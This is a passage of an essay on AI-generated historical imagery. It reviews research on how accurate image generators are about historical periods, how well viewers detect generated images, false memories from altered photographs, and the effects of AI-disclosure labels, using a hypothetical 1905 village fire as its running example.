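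FLUX.1 produced too many men compared with GPT-4o's estimates, even in cooking scenes, where the estimates were mostly women until the 20th century. It also produced too many women in scenes of 17th- and 18th-century education. All three models generally overrepresented white people, though less so in scenes of the 21st century.

The researchers acknowledge that the baseline is the weak part of the study. It is GPT-4o's estimate of a world average, because the instructions told the model not to focus on one region. Pictures of a kitchen in Delft and a kitchen in Kyoto could both be accurate, yet each would deviate from that average. GPT-4o's estimates differed from published statistics on education, agriculture and work by an average of under five points, but those statistics covered gender and continent, not race, and went back only to the 19th century. The finding about male cooks probably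 holds despite these doubts, since few historians would expect men to have done most of the cooking in 18th-century homes. Smaller gaps between the pictures and the baseline may reflect errors in GPT-4o's estimates as much as errors in the pictures.

Adjusting a generator to counter present-day bias can cause errors in the other direction. For example, Google's Gemini generated racially diverse Nazi soldiers.

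### What newer generators get right

*Synthetic History* appeared at a major machine-learning conference in 2026, but newer systems have replaced all three models it tested. Those models' anachronism rates are therefore not a reliable guide to what a filmmaker would get today.

*TempViz* (Holtermann, Krebs and Lauscher, 2026) also tested older open models, but with human judges and subjects whose dates can be checked. Its prompts include the Berlin Wall on a particular day in 1983, demolished buildings before and after demolition, and maps of Europe in a given year. Two annotators judged 500 of the resulting images. No model applied the date correctly more than 75% of the time in any category, and for historical maps the rate fell as low as 15%. FLUX.1 produced the cleanest images, with no visible flaws in 87%, but got the date right in 38%. The much older Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose images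 had more flaws, got it right in 46%.

The best evidence on current systems comes from *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which compared 18 generators, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2.0. The research team works at Alibaba, which makes some of the models tested. One of the 56 criteria, "Temporal Characteristics", covers whether technology, clothing and architecture are right for the period. An image scores 0 for a clear defect, 60 for a pass and 100 for excellence. With Chinese prompts, GPT Image 2 averaged 69.56 on this criterion, and the weakest models averaged about 46.

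A pass is worth 60, so a model that averages 46 must have failed on at least 23% of its pictures. GPT Image 2, the leader, averaged 69.56, which could mean no failures and excellence in about a quarter of its pictures, or failure in 30% and excellence in the rest. It is clearly better at periods than the weakest models, but a filmmaker cannot tell from its score how often to expect a mistake. On the criterion for animals it averaged only 42.64, so at least 29% of the relevant pictures failed.

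The judge in this benchmark is a model that Li and colleagues trained on ratings from 80 art-school graduates in fields such as photography and directing. It ranks generators much as human experts do, but those experts were not historians. Automatic judges have done poorly on dates elsewhere. In *TempViz*, the best of them, GPT-5, scored 72, while random answers scored about 48. Small differences between generators on this criterion are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

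### What the pictures leave out

A set of images can misrepresent an event even if it contains no wrong objects. In *Memory of the multitude and representation in AI-generated images of war*, Laba, Roman and Parmelee (2025) studied 200 images of Russia's war in Ukraine generated by Midjourney 6.1, Adobe's Firefly Image 3 and Stable Diffusion. The war is recent and has a vast photographic record, so it is easier to tell what the generated images leave out. Some of the 23 prompts were neutral, some took a Ukrainian or Russian point of view, and others set up scenarios such as a film poster.

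The images often left out death, injury, and the suffering of children and refugees. They showed mainly cities, although the war has also been fought in fields and villages. The researchers attribute this to a combination of factors, including the archives behind the training data and the companies' wish to avoid commercial risk.

News photographs of the war in Ukraine also show few casualties. Laba and colleagues cite research in which wounded or dead people appeared in only 1 to 2% of the pictures on Russian and Ukrainian news sites. In another study, injured Ukrainian civilians appeared in less than 3% of the photographs in *The New York Times*. A generator could therefore be faithful to the published photographs and still give a false idea of the war. Graphic images were far more common in British newspapers' coverage of the 2006 war between Israel and Lebanon, where they made up 23 to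 30% of the photographs. How much the generators appear to have sanitised the war depends on which coverage they are compared with. Either way, a filmmaker who relies on the generated images will show a war with few casualties.

Company filters remove some scenes. Park, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Lost When Memory Becomes Media?*, used one of Google's image generators to turn 82 oral-history interviews with migrants and refugees into sequences of six pictures. Safety filters blocked images for 16 of the 82. For the others, dress and buildings scored about 4.1 out of 5 for plausibility, though the scores came from another Google model. The researchers were more worried about clichés. Generators tend to fall back on lone figures, borders and dark rooms, which can replace the particular objects a witness mentions. In the village, a generic crowd running from a fire would replace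 the church bell and the bedding, which are among the few details with a source.

Starting from a real photograph helps only when the tool adds little to it. *Towards Archival Engagement With AI* reports a trial of three commercial tools on 33 photographs from an Arizona Historical Society exhibition about Tucson. Skybox often produced historically inaccurate results when a scene contained people or markers of their identity. LTX Studio was more consistent but introduced subtler distortions. DeeVid's output was stable, mainly because it changed little. The sample is small, but one would expect this pattern, because a photograph is evidence only of what it shows.

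### Thirty details

Suppose that generators keep improving until headphones never appear in the 18th century. The burning village would still be full of unattested details: coats, hats, harness, the shape of a chimney, whether there was a dog. Say that there are thirty of them, that each has a 90% chance of being right, and that the chances are independent. The probability that all thirty are right is

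$$0.9^{30} \approx 0.042$$

or about 4%. On average three details would be wrong. Even at 99% for each detail, there is roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one error.

Treating the details as independent is too pessimistic, because a model that places the village in the right region will tend to get the hats, roofs and harness right together. If the thirty details were always either all right or all wrong, the chance of a picture with no errors would be 90%. The real figure is presumably between 4% and 90%. Nobody can narrow it down for this fire, because there are no sources to check these details against.

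Better training could make details like the chimneys more typical of the district and the year, which is often good enough. It cannot establish what the riders wore, because they may not have worn what was typical. If soldiers had carried out half of all such raids in the district and neighbours the other half, the best possible generator would show the riders in the right clothes about half the time, and only a new document could improve on that. A higher benchmark score therefore does not show that a filmmaker's picture of one particular night is accurate, because the benchmarks measure whether a scene suits its period.

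As image generators improve, their remaining errors also become harder to notice. A smartphone in a 1905 village is an obvious mistake. It is harder to spot a uniform from the right decade but the wrong regiment, or an accurate uniform on men who were actually farmers.

The style scores in HistVis suggest that a filmmaker who generated twenty versions of a scene to see which details are uncertain would be misled. SDXL's pictures covered a hundred different activities and started from many different fields of random noise, yet 93% of the 17th-century ones came out as engravings. If eighteen of the twenty versions showed uniforms, that would reflect training pictures with similar captions, but a viewer could easily take it as evidence about the raid.

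### Mirrors and paintings

Roland Meyer, the media scholar who pointed out that nobody could have filmed Marx, told DW that using generated images to fill gaps in the historical record is "a deceptive promise". He argues that generators mostly repeat existing visual clichés about the past, and that their images reflect our present rather than the past. The results seem plausible, he says, because they match what viewers expect.

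Meyer's argument fits some of the test results very well, such as the monochrome 1910s. *Architecture inside the mirage* (2026), a review of 600 generated images of buildings, reports an error that also fits: generators confuse medieval architecture with its later revivals, often from the 19th century. Carved ornament in the images was overdone, sometimes almost to the point of caricature. In such cases the generator reproduces a later period's idea of an earlier one. The argument is weaker at explaining absurd errors such as the 18th-century headphones, which no viewer expects. The plausible errors are likely to persist longer than the absurd ones.

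The historian Jürgen Zimmerer told DW that history is always an approximation, and that pretending there is film of an event makes something unclear seem clear. By this reasoning, a generated village scene would mislead even if every detail happened to be right, because it would imply knowledge that nobody has.

Defenders can answer that the thirty-detail calculation applies to a painter as much as to a generator. Artists have also spread lasting mistakes. The costumes for Richard Wagner's *Ring* at Bayreuth in 1876 included horned helmets, and Vikings wore horns in popular pictures for the next hundred years, although archaeologists have never found a horned Viking helmet. Zimmerer himself says images were contested sources long before AI, and mentions the retouched photographs of Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union. The defenders may be right, at least about accuracy. HistVis and the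 Alibaba benchmark did not give the same prompts to human illustrators, so they cannot show who makes fewer mistakes. A careful user who generates a scene, shows it to a historian of dress and corrects it may well do better than a hurried illustrator.

Zimmerer's point about false clarity applies less strongly to paintings, because they do not look like footage. DW adds that generators work at a far greater scale and that no director decides how they portray the past, although a director can still choose which result to use. Scale can make guesses harder to recognise. If ten museums hire ten illustrators to paint the raid, the illustrators will probably guess differently about the coats, and a visitor who sees several of the paintings may realise that nobody knows what the coats looked like. If the museums instead type similar prompts into the same generator, their pictures will probably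 agree, and the agreement will look like evidence that the coats are accurate.

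## Do viewers take generated images for records and remember them as such?

If ten museums showed nearly the same AI-generated image of a raid, the similarity would mislead visitors only if they took the images for records or later remembered them as records. Psychologists have tested both possibilities, mostly with portraits, snapshots and news pictures.

### Telling generated images from photographs

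Farooq and de Vreese (2025), in *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*, showed 292 people in the UK pictures that had circulated as disinformation or resembled such pictures. AI had generated half of the pictures. Each participant saw ten, for ten seconds apiece, and judged whether they were AI-generated. Participants recognised the less realistic generated images 67% of the time and the more realistic ones 54% of the time, and were slightly less confident about the more realistic ones. Emotional content made no significant difference, possibly because participants saw the pictures without the posts that would normally surround them.

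The study measured how realistic each picture was by averaging two ratings from 75 other people, who had judged beforehand how much it looked like a photograph and how far it showed something that could really happen. A picture of a burning village would score well on both, but neither rating covered whether a camera could have been there. That matters a great deal for pictures of the past, though hardly at all for current events.

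Other studies have found that people's ability to tell generated images from real ones ranges from near chance to quite good. In an online quiz run by Microsoft researchers, more than 12,500 players made about 287,000 judgements, of which 62% were correct (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*). In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 users were right only 54% of the time, but the pictures were chosen for their difficulty.

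People have not clearly become worse at detecting AI-generated images as generators have improved, at least for portraits. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, asked 1,664 people to judge 20 portraits each, a mix of real photographs and images from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, and they were right 85.2% of the time. A reanalysis of the data, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), gives 80.4% for the ChatGPT images and 88.9% for the Imagen ones. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, showed 524 people faces from five generators released between 2020 and 2025 and also found that faces from newer generators were not necessarily harder to spot. Training improved most scores, and the 342 people who returned five months later had kept the benefit.

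People had more trouble with photographs of ordinary objects. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested 136 lay participants on the kind of picture that people submit in consumer disputes, such as spoiled food or a damaged car. Participants were right 64.8% of the time overall, but on images from the two strongest generators, Gemini 3 Pro Image and Flux 2 Max, they scored 48.5% and 51.0%, which is about chance.

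None of these experiments used historical photographs, so a filmmaker has to guess which result applies. The disputed-goods pictures are probably the better guide. Kim and Kim found that participants who relied on texture, or on a painting-like look, did better than others, and Guo and colleagues saw overly smooth skin in more than half of the faces they examined from one of the generators. Viewers can inspect the skin in a sharp colour portrait that fills the screen, but a grey, grainy street scene from 1905 shows almost none. Tan and colleagues also wrote faults such as bad light and clutter into their prompts, because real evidence photographs have them. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* points out that generators can copy period faults as well, including the grain of late-2000s phone pictures.

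Specialists were more confident a few years ago. In 2024 the colouriser Marina Amaral still believed she could identify fake historical pictures by looking, according to The Star, which mentions glitches such as extra fingers. In its 2026 examples, DW found clues including the watermark of Google's video generator on the Iwo Jima clip and the misspelling "Momemnt of Explosion" on the Chernobyl one. Anyone reposting the clips could crop out the watermark or correct the spelling.

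The experiments also make the task easier than it is in everyday life, because participants know that some of the pictures are generated and are asked to find them. Someone watching a documentary or scrolling through a feed gets no such prompt. Many of those people will be older or on a phone. Among phone users in Kim and Kim's sample, accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points with each year of age, or about 24 points between ages 25 and 65. The decline among computer users was less than half as steep.

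Viewers who look for fakes will also reject some genuine photographs. If a viewer as good as Kim and Kim's average participant, who was about 85% accurate on both kinds, went through 100 pictures of a historical event, five of them generated, the viewer would catch four of the five fakes and reject about fourteen genuine photographs. *TimeCapsule* (2026) reports something similar for prose. Two experts judged genuine Victorian passages alongside machine imitations, and each mistook 40 to 50% of the genuine passages for machine work. One expert caught every imitation, partly because the prose was a little too clear and concrete. The other accepted 40% of the imitations as genuine, apparently in part because they were dull. Two readers are too few to establish a rate.

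### What altered photographs do to memory

A viewer briefly fooled by an image may not remember it later. The founding experiment on the lasting effects of altered images predates image generators. In *Changing History*, Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007) used a consumer photo editor to alter two protest pictures. They added a crowd on both sides of the tanks in the famous photograph from Beijing in 1989, and they added police and aggressive-looking demonstrators to a picture of a peaceful anti-war march in Rome in 2003. First 187 Italian students and then 112 older adults saw either the original or the altered version of each picture, with a caption naming the event, and answered questions from memory.

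People who saw the altered Beijing picture gave higher estimates of the number of people there. The altered Rome picture had a larger effect. According to *Sacchi et al 2007*, a study guide for students, 67% of the students who saw it said that demonstrators had been injured, compared with 34% of those who saw the original. Older adults who saw the altered Rome picture were less willing to join a similar protest. The added crowd in Beijing did not make students rate that event as more violent, so each picture seems to have changed beliefs mainly about what it showed.

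It is less certain that these were memories. The participants had seen the picture only minutes before, and a student who had forgotten whether anyone was hurt in Rome could reasonably have inferred it from the police in the foreground. For someone telling history, a wrong inference is about as bad as a false memory. The difference would matter if inferences faded faster than memories, but the experiment took place in a single session and could not test this.

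In *Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs*, Nash used the same method with the torch relay before the 2012 London Olympics and the royal wedding of 2011, adding protesters and police to cheerful scenes. The effects were small. In the torch relay experiment, which had 203 participants, the altered picture changed the answers to three of nine questions, including one about the share of the crowd that had been protesting. The effects were about as large when the wedding picture was deliberately crude, with coarse pixels and a police motorcycle that had no front wheel, or when the relay picture carried a disclaimer. Nash concludes that a picture can change beliefs by making an event feel familiar and easy to imagine, even when viewers have reason to distrust it.

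Pictures can also persuade people that they remember something that never happened. The online magazine *Slate* showed its readers invented political events among real ones. Elizabeth Loftus says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Remember When?* that between 15 and 40% of readers reported a false memory, depending on the event. According to Nash's summary of the published analysis, the invented events included a handshake between President Obama and the former president of Iran, and people were most likely to remember those that suited their politics.

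### AI edits against a plain sentence

Loftus also worked on the best-known experiment with AI tools, *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024). 200 Americans looked at 24 photographs for two minutes, then played Pac-Man for two minutes. Depending on their group, they then saw the original photographs again, AI-edited versions, short AI videos made from the originals, or AI videos made from the edited versions. The edits changed 12 of the 24 pictures, for example by adding a military vehicle or changing a woman's expression. Everyone then answered questions about the original photographs.

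| Second set | False memories, out of 12 | Confidence in them, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Originals again | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| AI videos of the originals | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| AI-edited images | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| AI videos of the edited images | 4.6 | 5.4 |

Videos of edited images doubled the number of false memories, and people were more confident in those memories. The "AI-enhanced" label on the pictures did not prevent this. Animating an unedited photograph, as many people do with family portraits, produced a rise in false memories small enough that it could be due to chance. The pattern was the same for the four documentary and archival pictures as for pictures of daily life and news.

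The doubling amounts to only two to three extra details out of twelve. Part of the gap may exist because the comparison group saw the true pictures twice, which presumably refreshed their memories, while people in the edited groups saw each altered scene in its true form only once.

In *Face/Off*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023) compared the effects of fake videos and false text. They had 436 people read descriptions of film remakes, some real and some invented, such as a version of *The Matrix* starring Will Smith. Some participants also watched a deepfake clip, in which AI had put the new actor's face into the original film. On average, 49% claimed to know of an invented remake, and the clip made no significant difference. For *The Matrix*, the rate was 39% with the clip and 45% with text alone, and for *Captain Marvel* it was 75% with the clip and 70% with text alone.

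The 49% is a high estimate because the researchers counted anyone who said they had heard of the film, and everyone had just read about it. Once participants learned that some of the films were fake, they rated the invented ones at about 30 out of 100 for truthfulness and the real ones at 66. The comparison between clip and text is more reliable, since the same loose standard applied to both. Murphy and colleagues also cite an earlier study of fabricated news stories in which deepfakes were not reliably worse than text. But in a 2010 experiment that they describe, people who watched a doctored video of another participant cheating were three times as likely to sign a statement that they had witnessed it as people who had only heard that such a video existed.

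*Face/Off* gives defenders of generated illustration some support. If a false sentence misleads as well as a fake video, then the main danger is saying false things, and historians already have ways of dealing with that. But the remake study tested a claim that fits in one line, while Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested details like an extra vehicle in the background, which a writer would have no reason to mention. The riders' coats are that kind of detail. Neither experiment compared text and pictures on such details, and doing so would probably be the most useful comparison for documentary makers.

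### Seeing the same picture again

People are more inclined to believe a written claim when it is repeated. In *Does repetition increase the credibility of AI-generated images?*, Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same is true of pictures. Participants looked at real photographs and generated images, then rated the credibility of those pictures and of new ones. They rated the repeated pictures as more credible, whether photographed or generated, and the effect was consistent across many kinds of image.

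Repetition therefore doesn't help viewers tell records from inventions, since it raises belief in both. This finding applies only indirectly to the ten museums with similar prompts, because the experiment repeated identical images and did not test whether ten slightly different burning villages would reinforce each other. Nash cites studies in which people came to accept repeated written statements that they had at first known to be untrue. If repetition works the same way with pictures, a viewer who correctly identified the fire as generated the first time might be less sure after the fifth.

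### From recent scenes to events nobody remembers

Most of these experiments test memory for something participants saw a few minutes earlier, whereas the audience for history was never there. The Beijing picture is the nearest thing to a historical test. Sacchi and colleagues' students were about 22 on average, so most would have been small children in 1989 and had learned of the protest from news or school. The altered picture still changed their estimates. But that result covers one question about one very famous event, and the students already knew the real photograph, or at least had the chance to. The experiments don't show what would happen if a misleading picture were someone's first encounter with an event, a question raised in the study guide.

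Having no first-hand memory of an event could make viewers either less or more likely to misremember it after seeing a generated film. Someone who knows nothing about the village has no true memory to lose and may treat the film as a film, but also has no memory that would contradict it. Psychologists often explain false memory by *source monitoring*. People do not store a reliable record of where a mental image came from, so they work it out later from clues such as how vivid and plausible it is. Someone who recalls a burning roof six months later has to decide whether they saw it in a photograph, a feature film or a generated clip. If the clip was vivid, plausible and grainy, the clues suggest that the source was a photograph.

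Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, warns in Wise (2025), *Fears history is being rewritten with AI technology*, that "We can't 'unsee' images," and gives the example of the generated picture of the Pope in a white puffer jacket. But many people remember that picture as a famous fake, so people can remember an image without remembering it as a record. The journalists in that report also generated a picture of Hitler and Churchill in a warm embrace within seconds. However realistic it looked, it would fool few people who know who the two men were, because it contradicts what they know.

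The risk is therefore greatest when nothing viewers know rules the image out. The image has to show a period that had cameras and the kind of event that happened then. The *Slate* result suggests that the risk is higher if the event fits what the viewer already suspects. It is also higher when, as with the village fire, no genuine picture exists for comparison.

The remaining condition is a missing caption, the one the filmmaker can't fully control. In the cinema, the fire scene comes with the teacher's letter and a narrator, but someone may then post eight seconds of it with the words "village raid, 1905". Those words are true, so a careful viewer who looked up the raid would find the letter and conclude that the footage was genuine.

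## Do labels protect trust in generated and genuine images?

Anyone who reposts an eight-second clip of the burning village can drop the caption, so the filmmaker might put "AI-generated" in the corner of every frame. Researchers use the term disclosure for telling the audience, by label, caption, narration or credits, that an image is generated. A label ought to stop viewers from mistaking the fire for real footage. It might also make them distrust the rest of the film, including the teacher's letter, or change how they see real photographs. Researchers have tested these effects mostly on news stories and social media posts, and the results apply only partly to history.

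### One article, four pictures

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, gave 2,870 UK adults the same article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site run by academics. Some readers saw the article's original agency photograph, and others saw an image that DALL·E had generated to match it closely. Within each group, some readers also saw a line of text under the picture, which was the agency's credit for the photograph or a notice that DALL·E had made the generated image. Readers then chose whether they wanted the site's weekly newsletter, answered yes or no to whether the image was AI-generated, and rated the site.

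| Picture shown | Said it was AI-generated | Wanted the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Photograph, agency credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| Generated image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| Generated image, labelled | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Nearly half of the readers who saw the real photograph without a credit said AI had made it. Many readers may have been guessing, since the question had no "unsure" option and they gave almost the same answers about the unlabelled generated image. The result therefore doesn't show that half the public actively distrusts news photographs.

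The last row is more worrying for a filmmaker who plans to rely on a label. Almost half of the people shown a notice under the picture saying that it was generated answered that it was not, although readers spent an average of more than 90 seconds on the page. A small label on a moving picture may work no better.

Newsletter sign-ups barely differed between the four groups, and the sample was large enough to rule out an average effect of more than about eight percentage points. But readers who believed the picture was AI-generated were about 10 points less likely to want the newsletter and rated the site's quality lower, even if they had seen the real photograph.

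Adena and colleagues conclude that a generated image raises demand when readers don't notice it and lowers demand when they do. The first claim is harder to accept. Among readers who were wrong about the picture's origin, those shown the generated image thought it was real, while those shown the photograph thought it was AI-generated. Comparing these groups therefore means comparing readers who trusted the picture with readers who were suspicious of it. When the researchers grouped readers only by what they believed, demand was the same for a generated image that readers thought was real as for a photograph they thought was real.

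The belief may not have caused the drop either. The researchers randomly assigned pictures and labels but not beliefs, and readers who disliked the article may have been more likely to say afterwards that its picture was fake. To address this, the researchers used the random assignment of labels to estimate the effect of belief. The estimate for the newsletter was too imprecise to be conclusive, but the estimate for the site's perceived quality was clearly negative. Readers also rated the site lower on average with the labelled generated image than with the credited photograph. A label therefore probably reduces trust somewhat, but the 10-point figure compares two kinds of reader and may not reflect the label's effect.

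Distrust of a generated image could spread to the material around it. One participant commented, "I assume the whole article, not just the photo, is AI generated." A viewer of the village film who reasoned the same way would conclude that the teacher's letter was generated too.

### Did the village burn?

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six with real news photographs and six with pictures that AI had generated or altered. The fakes had circulated on social media, and one showed the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring, which he never did. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six fakes, chosen at random, carried a label that said either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really taken place.

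Both labels lowered belief by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.27 to 0.28 standard deviations). The difference in wording had no detectable effect. In an earlier American study that Pawelczyk and colleagues use for comparison, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by about half as much.

People who had seen labelled posts also rated unlabelled ones 0.019 higher, presumably because they assumed that a fake would have been labelled. The researchers call this the implied authenticity effect. The rise was 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled fakes. The second figure could be due to chance, and the experiment was too small to show whether the two rises really differ.

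A rough calculation shows when partial labelling is worth having. If labels reach a share $c$ of the generated pictures that people see, the loss of belief in labelled fakes outweighs the gain for unlabelled ones when

$$0.09\,c > 0.019\,(1-c)$$

which holds once $c$ exceeds about 17%. Actual coverage is higher than that in at least one corner of history content. Possin, in *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte*, examined 100 generated Facebook posts about Nazi concentration camps from the summer of 2026 and found that 44% carried a label from the platform or the account. Facebook's owner, Meta, had labelled 52% of the still images but only 16% of the videos. The sample was not random, and the calculation assumes that people notice labels on Facebook as often as they did in the experiment. Still, it suggests that imperfect labelling does more good than harm.

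The experiment is less reassuring about labels on illustrations of real events. Most of its fakes showed things that had not happened, so a label that made people doubt the event made them more accurate. But the village fire did happen. If an "AI-generated" label leads viewers to doubt it, the label has stopped them from mistaking the image for a genuine one but given them a false belief about the event. Pawelczyk and colleagues recognise that people may know a picture is generated and still believe, correctly, in the event, but they did not ask about the two judgements separately.

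In the very different setting of profile pictures, Long and Xiao's *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* found that disclosing the use of AI mostly changed what people thought of the picture, not of the person in it. Among people who considered themselves less knowledgeable about AI, disclosure lowered ratings of both. If history audiences respond similarly, many viewers will judge a generated image of a fire separately from the fire itself, but those least familiar with AI will have the most trouble doing so.

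According to Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure on Perception*, people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than ones labelled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced". But "AI-assisted" would be a strange description of a fire scene generated entirely by a model. A label such as "AI-generated scene, based on a letter of 1905" would be more accurate and would help viewers see what they can still believe. None of these experiments tested a label of that kind.

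The German participants were also 31 years old on average and very comfortable online, and only four of the 877 were 65 or older. A television history programme would probably have a much older audience, and in this experiment older participants tended to believe pictures slightly more.

### Giving a reason

In *Perceived Legitimacy Matters*, a study of 1,171 participants, Li and Lu (2026) tested several explanations a news organisation could give when disclosing that an image was AI-generated. Generated images lowered trust in the organisation compared with real photographs, whatever the explanation. But people reacted better when the organisation said it had used AI to protect victims' privacy than when it said it was saving money or gave only a plain notice. Li and Lu attribute the difference to whether people saw the use as legitimate.

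This is consistent with the flat sign-up figures for the free newsletter in Britain, because people's attitudes can shift without changing whether they sign up. Li and Lu measured attitudes, and Adena and colleagues also found lower ratings for the site that ran a labelled generated image.

Historians may use a generated image because no photograph exists, a reason newsrooms seldom have. This seems at least as legitimate as protecting privacy, since the filmmaker did not choose a generated image over a real one. It also makes Li and Lu's results less comparable, because the penalty they measured is the gap between a generated image and a real photograph. The maker of the village film is choosing among a generated fire, a drawn one, actors with torches, and a narrator reading over a shot of the river. A generated fire might reduce trust compared with some of these but not others, and experiments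 that use photographs as the baseline don't measure those differences.

### Two ways to lose faith in a real record

People who learn that any picture might be generated may start to doubt genuine ones too, even if no one has tried to deceive them. In the portrait experiment by Kim and Kim, people who were looking for fakes rejected roughly one real photograph in seven. Labels on generated images seem to help a little, since belief in real photographs rose slightly in the German experiment. A credit on the genuine photograph also helps a little, and in Britain it cut the share of readers who thought the photograph was AI-generated by about four percentage points.

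Trust can also fall because some people benefit from doubt. Once fakes are common, people can gain an advantage by dismissing genuine records as fakes, which the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend. When Amnesty International published a damaging report on Syria, President Bashar al-Assad replied, "You can forge anything these days."

The best experimental evidence comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about a real politician's offensive remark or watched it on video. Some then saw a reply that the researchers had written for the politician, while others saw no reply. In one reply, the politician emphasized how hard it had become to know what was true. In another, the politician blamed opponents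 and appealed to supporters.

When the remark had appeared in writing, the two replies raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations across the pooled experiments. In the first experiment, the share of people who would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Supporters of the other party also became less opposed. When the remark was on video, the replies failed to raise support in three of four comparisons. The exception was the reply that blamed opponents, tested in November 2022, just after an election.

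There is weaker evidence that the replies worked by making people doubt the facts. In the fifth experiment, which measured this belief most directly, 44% of those who saw no reply believed that the politician had made the remark, compared with 35 or 36% of those who saw one. The earlier experiments gave mixed results on belief. Crying fake was only slightly more effective than a plain denial, and the difference could be due to chance, so part of the dividend may be what liars have always gained from denying things. A single false claim did not lower people's trust in the media compared with silence, although that trust was already low. In a separate experiment, the same researchers found that fact-checking can eliminate the politician's gain.

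These were American politicians and voters, but the difference between text and video matters for the village. The genuine records of the fire are a letter and a dictated memory, and denial worked against text. Somebody who wanted to clear the riders of blame, perhaps a government that had sent them, could call the letter a forgery without mentioning AI. A generated film would give such a person something fake to point at, and viewers who had seen the letter only in that film might not separate the genuine letter from the generated scenes.

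The protection that video had may also have shrunk. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in the fourth, and people can now generate convincing video themselves.

### Real photographs taken for AI

In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a crowd waiting for Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was an AI fake. The claim was easy to refute because thousands of people had been there and many had filmed it. For a photograph of a village street in 1902, there might be no witnesses or other images to confirm that it is genuine.

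Software has made some of the clearest labelling mistakes with old photographs. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, posted a scan of a film photograph he took at the 1984 NBA finals, and Instagram tagged it "Made with AI", according to The New York Sun's *Meta Erroneously Tags Former White House Photographer’s Shot of 1984 NBA Finals*. Souza suspected that a change to Adobe's cropping tool had caused the tag. Meta's system also missed many AI-generated pictures, according to heise online's *Meta labels real photos as AI-generated*, and the company later changed the label's wording to "AI info".

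Asking a chatbot whether an image is genuine may not help. Digital Watch's *AI chatbots misidentify images they created* describes a Columbia University review in which seven leading AI systems could not verify any of ten authentic news photographs.

Other images are partly real. In August 2026 a colour picture circulated on X with the caption "Morning prayers before milk. England, 1944." A detection tool rated it 99% likely to be AI-generated. Lead Stories' *Real 1944 Photo Is AI Enhanced* (2026) traced it to a genuine black-and-white photograph in the Imperial War Museums. Someone had used AI to add colour, sharpen some of the children's faces and redesign the cups. The tool was right to flag the file, but anyone who relied on its score alone would have wrongly concluded that the scene never happened.

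A fake image can also lead people to doubt a genuine one. Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Photo Labeled With Recycled Caption 'Bengali Woman Carrying A British Merchant'*, exposed a generated picture, dated 1903, whose caption came from a genuine photograph. A reader who remembers only that the picture of the woman carrying the merchant was fake may later dismiss the real photograph.

In the open letter *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (Digital History and Memory network, January 2026), German memorials and other institutions write that users "increasingly question even authentic historical documents". Their staff see visitors' comments every day and are well placed to notice this, but the letter gives no figures. People also deny the authenticity of Holocaust photographs without help from AI. *Auschwitz survivor's comments misrepresented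 as Holocaust denial* (Wise, 2025) examined a clip from an interview with Eva Schloss, Anne Frank's stepsister, which people shared with the false claim that she had called all Holocaust photographs fake. Image generators make such claims easier to believe, but there is little evidence so far of how much easier.

### When to tell the audience

A filmmaker who labels generated images avoids deceiving viewers but may lose some of their trust, while leaving the label out does not reduce trust until somebody finds out. In *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025), an experiment with 997 people, participants did not find articles with an AI byline from the start significantly less credible than articles with a human one. When they learned only later that AI had been involved, they trusted both the article and its source less. These results are preliminary and concern written news, and the loss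 of trust that Li and Lu found suggests that open disclosure reduces trust more for pictures.

Suppose that a label costs the film an amount of trust $c$, that exposure would cost it $d$, and that the chance of exposure is $p$. Concealment preserves more trust only if

$$p\,d < c$$

Hiding the use of generated images looks like a worse choice the longer a film stays in circulation. An OpenAI tool that looks for a hidden watermark detected Thompson's fake 1903 image, and anyone can repeat such a check years after a broadcast. Colleagues who worked on the film also know how it was made. Even a filmmaker who is never caught has misled viewers about what the riders looked like, and calculations about trust leave this out.

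Labels put honest makers at a disadvantage. Their images lose whatever trust a label takes away, while an account that posts a similar image without one can pass it off as a photograph, and may even gain a little trust because other people's pictures are labelled. Better enforcement by platforms would narrow that gap.

Within the film, the most promising approach is for the narrator to say, before the flames appear, that nobody photographed the fire and that the scene is generated from the teacher's letter. The narrator thus tells viewers early on that the fire was real and why the scene is generated. An eight-second clip won't include that narration, however, so the filmmaker still needs the label in the corner, even if half the people who see it don't take it in.

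## Do generated images bring viewers closer to events or detach them?

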